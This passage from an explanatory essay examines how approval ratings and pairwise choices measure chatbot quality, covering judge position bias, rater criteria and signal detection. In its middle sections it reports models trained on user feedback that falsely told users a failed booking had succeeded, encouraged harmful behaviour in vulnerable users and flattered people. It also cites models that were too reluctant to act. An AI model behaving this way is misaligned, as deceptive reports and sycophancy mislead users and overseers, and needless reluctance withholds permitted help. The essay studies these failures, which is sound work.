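Small models generally show more position bias, with exceptions, and which position they favor varies. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) audited 21 judges and found less position bias in leading models and those that reason before answering, though some still had a noticeable amount. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order of two summaries affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 cases. It picked the second position in both orders in 794 of them and the first position in both orders in one. Long texts seem to be difficult even for stronger judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 contradicted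 itself when the order changed on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

These rates partly depend on how similar the responses are. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six judges compare school texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they were to understand. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and for 96% of the quarter furthest apart. Position matters most when two texts are nearly equal, and a mistake about such a pair does little damage to a ranking. Gemma-3-4B, a small judge, gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of all pairs, yet its ranking matched the teachers' almost as well as that of a judge that did so for 78%.

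The usual remedy is to show every pair in both orders and average the results. This stops either response from benefiting from its position, but the average still understates the difference between them. Suppose a judge favours the first position so strongly that k = −2 in the earlier formula for position. The yeast response then wins 99.7% of the time when it comes first and 10% when it comes second. The average of 55% still favours the yeast response, but by much less than the unbiased 76%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes this effect in experiments where language models chose between texts written by people and by models. Order decided 40% of the choices in the median run and 84% in the worst.

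A developer can recover the true gap by averaging z values, as in the word tests, or by estimating the position effect and the quality of the responses together, as *DIAL* (2026) does. Both methods need enough labels to measure win rates close to 0% or 100%, and both assume that position adds the same amount to every comparison. Swapping the order doesn't remove a bias toward longer responses, because a response's length doesn't change with its position.

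### Judging responses alone or side by side

Seeing two options together can change what people value, even without a bias towards length or position. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary tended to offer more than those shown the larger.

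Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but they can tell that a torn cover is a defect. The cover therefore matters most when people see one dictionary, and seeing a second makes the number of entries matter more. In a second experiment, students set salaries for two programmers, one with better grades and one with more experience. They said they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than the experience. As Hsee predicted, they set a higher salary for the programmer with better grades when they judged a programmer alone, and for the one with more experience when they compared the two.

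Hsee (1998) found the same kind of reversal with dinnerware. People valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, but only when they judged the sets separately. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of the 1998 experiments with 403 people. The preference for the smaller option in separate judgments appeared again in all three. The opposite preference in side-by-side judgments was weaker than in the original, and in one experiment too small to distinguish from zero.

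If raters of chatbots behave like this, a response doesn't have a single μ. Suppose response A is one unit more complete than B, and B is one unit more polished. A rater who sees one response at a time gives completeness a weight of 0.3 and polish a weight of 0.7, so B leads by 0.4. When the rater sees the two side by side, the weights are reversed and A leads by 0.4. Bansal and colleagues suspected this kind of change when ratings and choices produced different winners.

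Hsee's results are compatible with those of Tripathi and colleagues because comparison makes differences of any kind easier to see. Its effect depends on how the responses differ, so it could draw attention to substance in the dictionary experiment and to style with the model judges. If one response leaves out an important cause of dense bread, a novice baker may notice the gap only by reading the other. If both give the same advice but one sounds more confident, the difference in confidence stands out.

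Which format is closer to the experience of a user who sees only one response? Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that people who compare options overestimate how much the difference will matter once they have just one of them. They asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems. One group compared several sales figures and predicted their happiness at each, from 1 to 9. Other groups considered only one figure:

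| Copies sold | Comparing all the figures | Considering only this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 160 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 240 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Someone who has sold 80 copies of a book of poems is almost as pleased as someone who has sold 240. Hsee and Zhang think people who judge one option alone can usually tell good from bad, but not how good or how bad. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments with 824 people in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. The poem result replicated, but a result about how people feel after copying out positive or negative words did not.

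An approval rating therefore seems better for predicting whether users will be content with the response they get. A model that wins 70% of comparisons may please users hardly more than its rival does. But users can be content with a response that didn't help them. Someone with chest pain might approve a reassuring answer and learn what it left out only by seeing another that recommends calling an ambulance. A comparison is more useful for finding serious faults that are hard to spot in a single response, because it shows the rater a second response that the user wouldn't see.

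### Ties and pairs of bad responses

When two responses are equally good, quality drops out of the formula for choices and only the bias remains:

P(A over B) = Φ((b_A − b_B)/√2)

If the longer response has an advantage of 0.5, it wins 64% of these pairs. A reward model trained on them learns to score longer responses higher but learns nothing about quality. Approval ratings would contain the same bias if length had an equally large effect in both formats, but they can give both responses the same label, which allows for the possibility that neither is better.

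Such pairs can be very common. Annotators in *PRIMEAPE* compared responses on five criteria and could call a tie on each. They called ties in 94.6% of judgments about safety, 72.4% about truthfulness and 42.7% about relevance, but in only 13.8% about overall quality. If they had been forced to pick the more truthful response, something other than a perceived difference in truthfulness would have decided almost three-quarters of their choices.

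A judge may not call a tie even when it can. Tripathi and colleagues gave their model judges pairs of responses that followed the formatting instructions equally well. The judges called a tie in 2% to 7% of comparisons, although they gave the two responses identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* also called far fewer ties than people did. When the five best judges all agreed on a verdict that people rejected, the people had usually called a tie.

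Two bad responses create a similar problem. In the experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, the correct answer to a puzzle about passengers on a bus is 38. A chatbot had answered 15, and in the assertive rewrite this answer is "indisputable". Suppose a rater must choose between that rewrite and a hesitant response that says 20. If the rater thinks both are equally wrong, they may choose the assertive one for its tone, and training then favours the confident mistake. A rater who judged each response separately could give both a thumbs down, as long as they worked out the correct answer.

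Choices between bad responses can still be worth collecting. If both responses give the wrong dose of a medicine but one tells the reader to check with a pharmacist, a choice records which is less dangerous, while two thumbs down don't. But the developer can't tell this choice apart from one a rater made because of tone.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

A fixed response-specific bias can't create the cycles that Lambert warns about, since each response still has one overall score. A cycle needs raters to use different reasons for different pairs. Suppose three responses differ in accuracy and length:

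| Response | Accuracy out of 10 | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 100 |
| B | 8 | 200 |
| C | 7 | 300 |

Suppose response A is the most accurate and the shortest, C is the least accurate and the longest, and B is in between, one point of accuracy from each. A rater who overlooks one-point gaps and prefers longer responses chooses B over A and C over B. But the rater notices the two-point gap between A and C and chooses A. If all three pairs appear equally often and the winner is chosen at the same rate in each, a Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score. If the data include only the two close pairs, the model ranks C, the least accurate response, highest.

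A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if each rater is consistent. If one rater ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Approval rates can't form a cycle, because each response gets a single number, but the raters still disagree.

Random choices produce cycles too. If a coin toss decides each of the three pairs, the chance of a cycle is one in four. The number of cycles in a dataset is therefore weak evidence about the judges unless we know roughly how many would arise by chance.

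Cycles seem to be rare when model judges compare texts on one main quality. Brocai and Becker counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the texts, and found practically no cycles in six judges' verdicts on either school texts or student essays. They did find many triples in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C, with one judge in up to 29% of triples. This pattern can be reasonable, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

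Tripathi and colleagues found that two Llama 3 judges broke the expected order in 10.8% and 7.6% of cases on general chatbot responses. They counted a case whenever A beat B and B beat C but A failed to beat C, which would include ties between A and C as well as wins for C. One chatbot response can be more accurate while another has a better length or tone, so judges have more criteria to switch between than when they are asked only about readability.

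## Approval buttons in deployed chat products

The raters in most of these experiments judged whatever a researcher gave them. Users of a chat product choose their own questions and whether to rate the response. A company that trains on their clicks can't see what criterion they used, and it gets ratings only from the users who chose to give them.

### What a log of thumbs contains

A typical log entry contains a conversation, one response and one click, usually with no second response to the same prompt for comparison. The company also doesn't assign users to prompts at random, so people worried about chest pain rate the responses about it. The same person may rate generously after a pleasant chat and harshly after three failed attempts to fix a bug.

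Users also rarely click the buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers attributed this to the developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public tool that comments on research papers. Its users voted on 690 of 27,587 comments, or 2.5%, with 407 votes up and 283 down.

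The missing clicks are hard to interpret. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages in its data contain positive feedback, because satisfied users often just end the conversation. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of developers' follow-up messages, and it labeled about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. Developers have to explain what was wrong to get a better response, but they can continue working without comment when they are satisfied. Written feedback in the coding assistant is therefore more often negative than positive, although votes in the review tool are more often positive.

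The largest of these logs comes from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% of them had a thumbs up. The monthly figure rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. If everyone had rated and the criterion had stayed fixed, the rise would mean an improvement of about 0.4 on the quality scale. But the sample includes only people who chose to rate, and Sharma and colleagues warn that they may differ from other users and may rate mostly very good or very bad interactions.

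### The click as a second threshold

Users who click have made two decisions, whether they approve and whether their opinion is worth a click. Suppose a user clicks thumbs up only if perceived quality is at least t₊ above the criterion c, and thumbs down only if it is at least t₋ below. Then

P(thumbs up) = Φ(μ − c − t₊)

P(thumbs down) = Φ(c − t₋ − μ)

The table applies this to users with the lenient criterion from the bread example, c = 0.5.

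| Users' clicking habits | Yeast: share who click | Yeast: approval among clickers | Flour: share who click | Flour: approval among clickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers | 100% | 69% | 100% | 31% |
| Click only on strong feelings (t₊ = t₋ = 2.5) | 2.4% | 94% | 2.4% | 6% |
| Quicker to complain (t₊ = 3, t₋ = 2) | 1.2% | 50% | 6.7% | 0.3% |
| Quicker to praise (t₊ = 2, t₋ = 3) | 6.7% | 99.7% | 1.2% | 50% |

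The users' opinions are the same in every row. If users who are quick to complain see the yeast response and users who are quick to praise see the flour response, both responses get 50% approval and the ratings no longer show the difference in quality. The formulas contain only c + t₊ and c − t₋, so approvals alone can't separate a strict user from an easygoing one who seldom bothers to praise.

A simpler rule, which doesn't assume bell curves, is that the odds of approval among clickers equal the odds among all users multiplied by the ratio of satisfied users' click rate to dissatisfied users' click rate. For Claude, 79.8% approval among clickers would mean 66% among all users if satisfied users were twice as likely to click as dissatisfied ones, and 89% if they were half as likely. More clicks would hardly narrow that range, because with over half a million ratings the sampling error is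 already only about 0.05 percentage points. The rise between December and October could also have happened without any change in satisfaction, if the ratio of click rates had become 1.9 times as large.

A click can also mean more than one thing. The review tool has a button to mark a comment as resolved, and users clicked it on 24% of the comments they had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* suggests that some people use the button to dismiss comments they disagree with.

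### Earning approvals without better responses

A model can get more approvals by lowering the user's criterion. Suppose ten friendly turns have put a user in a generous mood and the criterion c falls from 0.5 to 0. The flour response now gets 50% approval instead of 31%, although it is no better and the user doesn't think it is. If the response instead flatters the user by praising their baking, and this adds 0.5 to its perceived quality, approval also rises to 50%, so the approval rate alone can't distinguish flattery from a lowered criterion.

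Having the same user choose between two responses removes the effect of a generous mood, but not the effect of flattery in only one of them. A user in a generous mood judges both responses by the same lower standard, so the yeast response still wins 76% of the time. If only the flour response contains flattery, the yeast response's share falls to 64%, because the flattery biases the user towards the flour response alone. A charming opening line in one response would affect the choice in the same way.

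The model can also change who clicks. Lowering the thumbs-up threshold t₊ from 2.5 to 2 raises the share of users who give the yeast response a thumbs up from 2.3% to 6.7%, though no one's opinion of it has changed. A forced choice has no such threshold if every user has to answer, but self-selection returns if the product lets users skip the comparison.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model to get approval from users played by other language models. They converted the simulated users' reactions into thumbs up or down and trained the model on these ratings with repeated rounds of KTO. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of the test situations, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to get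 a thumbs up.

In one situation, the model tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs down if the model admitted it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. This made its responses seem better to users without improving them. A forced choice might well have the same problem, because users could also prefer a false confirmation to an honest apology.

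In another situation, which resembled a criterion shift, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated later responses more generously, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic if it applies to every user.

They therefore also tested a mixed population in conversations that resembled therapy. Only 2% of the users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, and their background descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave properly with the rest. The overall approval rate would barely change as a result. If approval among the 2% rose from 20% to 90%, the average over all users would rise by only 1.4 points. A model has less scope to target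 outside annotators in this way, since it usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its response.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much in the therapy conversations, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking model stopped falsely claiming success but steered users away from booking instead. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't, often changed little after the harmful training.

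These results came from simulated users and small models, so they show what such training can produce, not how often it does. Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI withdrew an update to a product used by 500 million people a week.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday, April 27, the company responded by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

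OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how users' interactions change over time. A follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how that feedback entered the training. OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets the model use information from past conversations.

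Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses and so probably amplified the shift. OpenAI does not say that the thumbs ratings caused the shift, and it calls its account an early assessment.

Adding a signal can weaken an existing one without changing its scores. Suppose a plain response scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If training uses a weighted average, the plain response wins as long as the thumbs signal has less than 40% of the weight. Above 40%, the flattering one wins, although it still scores lower on the primary signal. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights or scores in either account.

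Before the launch, the update's results on OpenAI's datasets for checking behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison, or A/B test, seemed to like it. None of the checks required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style, but OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision.

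The A/B test was a weak safeguard because OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If flattery earns a thumbs-up in training, it will also earn one in the test, where it will count as an improvement. The measures also include users' preferences between responses shown side by side, but OpenAI doesn't report these preferences separately for this update, so we can't tell whether they would have given a better warning.

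OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and give more weight to testers' impressions. Problems with a model's behaviour can now block a launch even if the A/B results are good. The company also planned an early testing phase that users could opt into. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback, but neither account announces an end to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

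OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, have since tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user placed just before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement (agreement with a claim the model should have challenged) by 7 percentage points. The profile was added after training, so this result would apply even to a model that had never trained on thumbs ratings.

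### Learning from "love" reactions

Meta has published more detailed numbers than OpenAI on training with user reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can add to the Meta AI chatbot's responses. Users add one to about 0.1% of responses. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. Thumbs up were also linked to continued use, but more weakly.

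They trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a response would get a heart. Every response without one counted as a negative example, whether the user hated it or liked it but didn't click. The label therefore has a single, very high threshold, c + t₊, and depends on both the user's opinion and their habit of clicking. Even so, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version.

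Han and colleagues then trained two new versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, adding the heart score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of these versions or to a baseline, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
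| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are large in relative terms because hearts are rare. A 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. In the threshold model, a shift of only 0.07 in perceived quality would produce this rise, and a shift of less than 0.03 would produce the moderate version's gain. The confidence interval for that smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%.

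Random assignment balanced strict and lenient users across the versions, so the model itself must have caused the larger rise. But users may have sent more hearts because the responses were better, because they felt more generous or because they found more occasions to send one. The side effects suggest that better responses weren't the main reason. The model's tone became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones.

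The rise in "bye" looks like a change in who clicks. People often send a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive one sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished.

Users rarely send a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, so the reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to limit this effect.

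Han and colleagues also asked whether labels on unrelated conversations can teach a reward model to rank two responses to the same prompt. They took a public dataset of choices, kept one response from each pair and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. But the labels came from choices, as they did in the tests of KTO and BCO that split pairs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the criterion for approval shifts or when users decide whether to click.

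### Approval of conversations that may do harm

Sharma and colleagues used a language model to search the Claude log, a record of ordinary use, for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, moral judgments that weren't their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. In some, Claude agreed that the user was the target of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote entire messages for the user to send to a partner. All three kinds of flagged conversation had a higher share of thumbs up than the log as a whole, and the pattern held across topics.

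Users can report a problem with a thumbs down only if they know about it before clicking, and approval depended on whether they had noticed the harm. Approval was above average when the conversation showed that someone had adopted a false belief, but well below average when someone had acted on Claude's advice against their own values. Users often expressed regret in the conversations where they had acted against their values.

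This doesn't prove that people prefer such responses. Someone looking for confirmation may have a low threshold for approval, or may be unusually likely to click when pleased, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful response. Only a comparison between the two kinds of response on the same prompt could show which one people prefer.

### Agreement also wins choices

Choices between pairs of responses can also favour sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs from a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best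 predictors of which response won, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Between two otherwise equal responses, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a bias of about 0.2 on the quality scale.

In a second test, crowdworkers chose between a response that corrected a misconception and one that defended it persuasively. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no personal reason to want agreement. A reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false response higher than a helpful correction in 45% of the hardest cases.

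Agreement isn't always a fault, of course, since a user who is right deserves to hear it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore judged whether each user's claim was valid before measuring how far the responses agreed with it. They did this for three datasets of human choices:

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
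| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin on valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Margin on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

Each margin is the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. When two responses differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The pairs that Sharma and Tong's team analysed come from HH-RLHF, where much of the preference for agreement concerns claims that deserve agreement. The result from Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, is more worrying because agreement had its largest listed advantage there on mistaken claims about morals and relationships.

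The annotators and their instructions may explain part of the contrast. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF were told to choose as if they had written the requests, while annotators for Community Alignment were recruited in five countries to capture a range of values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that choices can reward flattery for particular combinations of claims, users and instructions, but don't teach it in general. They suggest checking preference data for these combinations and reweighting them before training.

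In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's researchers also tested whether a reward model favours the kinds of response that had earned extra thumbs-up ratings in the Claude log. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful validation or overly directive advice, and had a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness pick the best of up to 32 responses by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Picking from more responses did not change the share of harmful ones much. The reward model seemed to favour them less than the raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, though it didn't reliably avoid them. The prompts were artificial and the reward model had goals besides pleasing the user, so the difference can't be attributed to forced choices alone.

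## Estimating the criterion and combining both kinds of label

An approval rate depends on μ − c, so a low rate alone can't show whether the response was poor or the raters were strict. A developer can often separate the two by having raters label some of the same responses, by including responses of known quality, or by asking for choices as well as approvals.

### Raters who share responses

Give each response i a mean quality μᵢ and each rater r a criterion cᵣ. The approval formula becomes

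P(rater r approves response i) = Φ(μᵢ − cᵣ)

Education researchers call the logistic version the Rasch model, in which a student's ability replaces quality and a question's difficulty replaces the criterion. *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018) treats the Rasch model as a Bradley–Terry model that only compares items of different types, such as students with questions. An approval then counts as a win for the response over the rater's criterion.

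The zero of the scale is still arbitrary, because a constant added to every μ and every c cancels in μᵢ − cᵣ. The developer can set the average criterion to 0, which doesn't affect the differences between responses or between raters.

The problem is worse when the labels fall into separate groups. In the earlier example of a reversed order, only strict raters (c = 1.5) saw the yeast response and only lenient raters (c = −0.5) saw the flour response. The developer could add one constant to every score and criterion in the first group and a different constant to those in the second, and the model would still predict the same approval rates, so the yeast response could be better or worse than the flour response by any amount.

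Now let both groups also label a third response, which blames too little kneading and has a quality of 0.5:

| | Strict raters | Lenient raters |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast response | 31% | – |
| Kneading response | 16% | 84% |
| Flour response | – | 69% |

Among the strict raters, the yeast response leads the kneading response by z(0.31) − z(0.16), or 0.5. Among the lenient raters, the kneading response leads the flour response by z(0.84) − z(0.69), also 0.5. The yeast response is therefore better than the flour response by 1, which is the true gap, even though its raw approval rate was lower, at 31% compared with 69%. The kneading response's approval rates in the two groups also show that their criteria are z(0.84) − z(0.16) = 2 units apart.

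This indirect estimate is less precise because it combines the errors of four approval rates. With 100 labels per rate, the estimated gap of 1 has a standard error of 0.28. About 47 forced choices between the yeast and flour responses would measure the gap as precisely as those 400 approval labels.

A real rater usually labels each response only once, so a developer would estimate all the qualities and criteria together from a large table of labels. Shared responses have to link every rater to every other, directly or through a chain of raters. An ordinary chat log has hardly any such links, because each response goes to one user. If all raters are stricter about chest pain than about bread, even plenty of overlap doesn't reveal it, because the developer could add the same constant to the quality of every response about chest pain and to the criterion for that topic without changing how well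 the estimates fit the labels.

In *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025), Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser study what is lost when raters' criteria are unknown, assuming that raters perceive quality without error. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from such a rater can order two responses only if the rater's criterion lies between them. If criteria are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and two responses are 0.01 apart, only one rater in a hundred can tell them apart. A scale with k grades gives each rater k − 1 cut-offs, which divides the minimum number of raters by k − 1. A five-point scale needs a quarter of the minimum for thumbs. They expect errors in perception to make ranking harder.

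Repeated responses can measure drift in a single rater in the same way. If a rater approves 60% of a block of similar responses in the morning and 40% of the same block in the evening, and doesn't remember the first labels, the rater's criterion has risen by z(0.60) − z(0.40), or about 0.5.

### Responses of known quality

None of this shows whether a rater is *too* strict. To judge that, the developer needs responses of known quality and a rule about which of them deserve approval.

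A set of responses marked simply "good" or "bad" isn't quite enough to estimate a rater's criterion. Suppose a rater approves any response whose quality seems higher than 0.5. If the good responses in a test have a quality of 1 and the bad ones 0, the rater's criterion is at the midpoint, and the usual formula gives c = 0. If the bad responses have a quality of −1 instead, the midpoint drops to 0 and the same rater gets c = 0.5, which looks strict.

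In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by calculating the strength of the evidence for each question. They ask language models whether using a tool is wise in a given situation. In one question, a room is very dry, scored as −2, and the goal is 0. A humidifier would add 2 and bring the room to its goal, so the evidence for using it is +2. An industrial dehumidifier would subtract 3 and leave the room 3 steps further from the goal, so the evidence is −3. The right answer is yes whenever the evidence is above zero, and this boundary is the same for every model.

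Dong and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each model's share of yes answers. The slope measures sensitivity, and the criterion is the point where the curve crosses 50%. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could estimate well, 18 were too reluctant to say yes. Two same-size releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

These numbers are rough. The models responded to whether the evidence was positive or negative but hardly to how strong it was, and for 9 of the 21 models the share of yes answers never reached 50%, so the crossing point is an extrapolation. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on the sign and rank of each criterion. A model's criterion on this test also did not consistently predict its criterion on other tests, whereas its sensitivity agreed with three of the four they tried.

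They also separated strictness from a bias toward the word "no" by adding a reversed question, "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" meant that the model should act. A bias toward "no" raises the criterion in the original version and lowers it in the reversed one, so half the sum of the two criteria measures strictness and half the difference measures the bias. If the criteria are 4 and −3, strictness is 0.5 and the bias toward "no" is 3.5. Four of 16 models had a pattern much like this, and the other twelve were still biased against acting after the correction. A developer could try the same with people by asking some of them whether a response is good enough and others whether it needs improvement.

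### What a graded scale adds

Like a confidence scale, a five-star scale has several cut-offs that can each serve as a criterion. For the joke (mean quality 1, standard deviation 2) and the plain response (mean 0, standard deviation 1) from earlier, a rater whose four cut-offs are one unit apart would produce these ratings:

| Cut-off | Joke rated above it | Plain response rated above it | d′ from this cut-off alone |
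|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 89% | 93% | −0.25 |
| −0.5 | 77% | 69% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 31% | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 7% | 1.25 |

A developer with only thumbs would see one of these rows and might conclude that the joke was slightly worse, or much better. With all four, the developer can plot z of the joke's rates against z of the plain response's rates. The points lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.5, which is the plain response's standard deviation divided by the joke's. Sensitivity can then allow for the different spreads:

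d_a = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2)

Here d_a is 0.63, whichever cut-offs the rater used. Dividing it by √2 and applying Φ gives 67%, the share of forced choices that the joke wins.

*Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) shows how much this matters with real people. The researchers reanalysed 11 datasets in which 1,152 people had reported whether they saw a faint pattern or letter. The ordinary d′ from yes-or-no answers averaged 1.85. When the researchers used confidence ratings to allow for unequal spreads, sensitivity averaged 1.43, so the ordinary d′ was 29% higher. They also used response times, counting a fast yes as a more confident one, and got an average of 1.36, so the ordinary d′ was 36% higher.

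The gap was generally larger for people with strict criteria, so comparing raters by d′ would tend to overrate the strict ones. Unequal spreads may not explain the whole gap, though. Miyoshi and colleagues point out that confidence and response times often predict people's accuracy less well than the theory assumes, which would lower d_a.

Response times are appealing because a company can record them without asking the user anything. They would probably work less well for chatbot responses, since users spend most of the time before a click reading. A graded scale avoids that problem, but its cut-offs can still shift and can differ between raters, so a developer still needs to have raters score some of the same responses to compare their ratings.

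### Signal detection studies of language models

Researchers can test the theory's central claim more easily on language models than on people, because they can directly read the probability a model gives each answer. In people, changing how often signals occur should shift the criterion but not sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether the same is true of models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The study covered six models, each before and after post-training, which turns a model into an assistant.

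Each prompt gave the share of AI-written texts as either 20% or 80%. In 48 of 72 comparisons, the higher figure moved the criterion, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both figures, so the criterion had no room to move. The criterion shifted by 1.19 on average across all 72 comparisons, while d′ changed by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction.

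The separation between the criterion and d′ was only approximate, since d′ changed by a statistically reliable amount in 28 of the 72 comparisons. It was clearer in the 14 comparisons where the model's answers varied enough at both figures, because the criterion changed reliably in all 14 and d′ in three.

The size of the shift was less sensible. For an ideal observer, raising the share of AI texts from 20% to 80% raises the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The original models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40, which is too little, as is common in people. After post-training, five of the six shifted too much, by 3.67 to 10.93. One model's shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the share of human texts came first in the sentence. A developer can therefore move a model judge's criterion by telling it how many bad responses to expect, but can't count on moving it by the right amount.

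A better criterion also can't correct a judge that gets the order wrong. After post-training, Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −0.81 on short chat messages, so it judged human messages to be more AI-like than AI ones. Changing the criterion doesn't change that order, because it affects all the texts alike.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tried to move the criterion with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Three small models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, giving 168,000 trials. Cacioli treated correct answers as signals and wrong ones as noise. The evidence was the average log-probability the model gave the words of its own answer.

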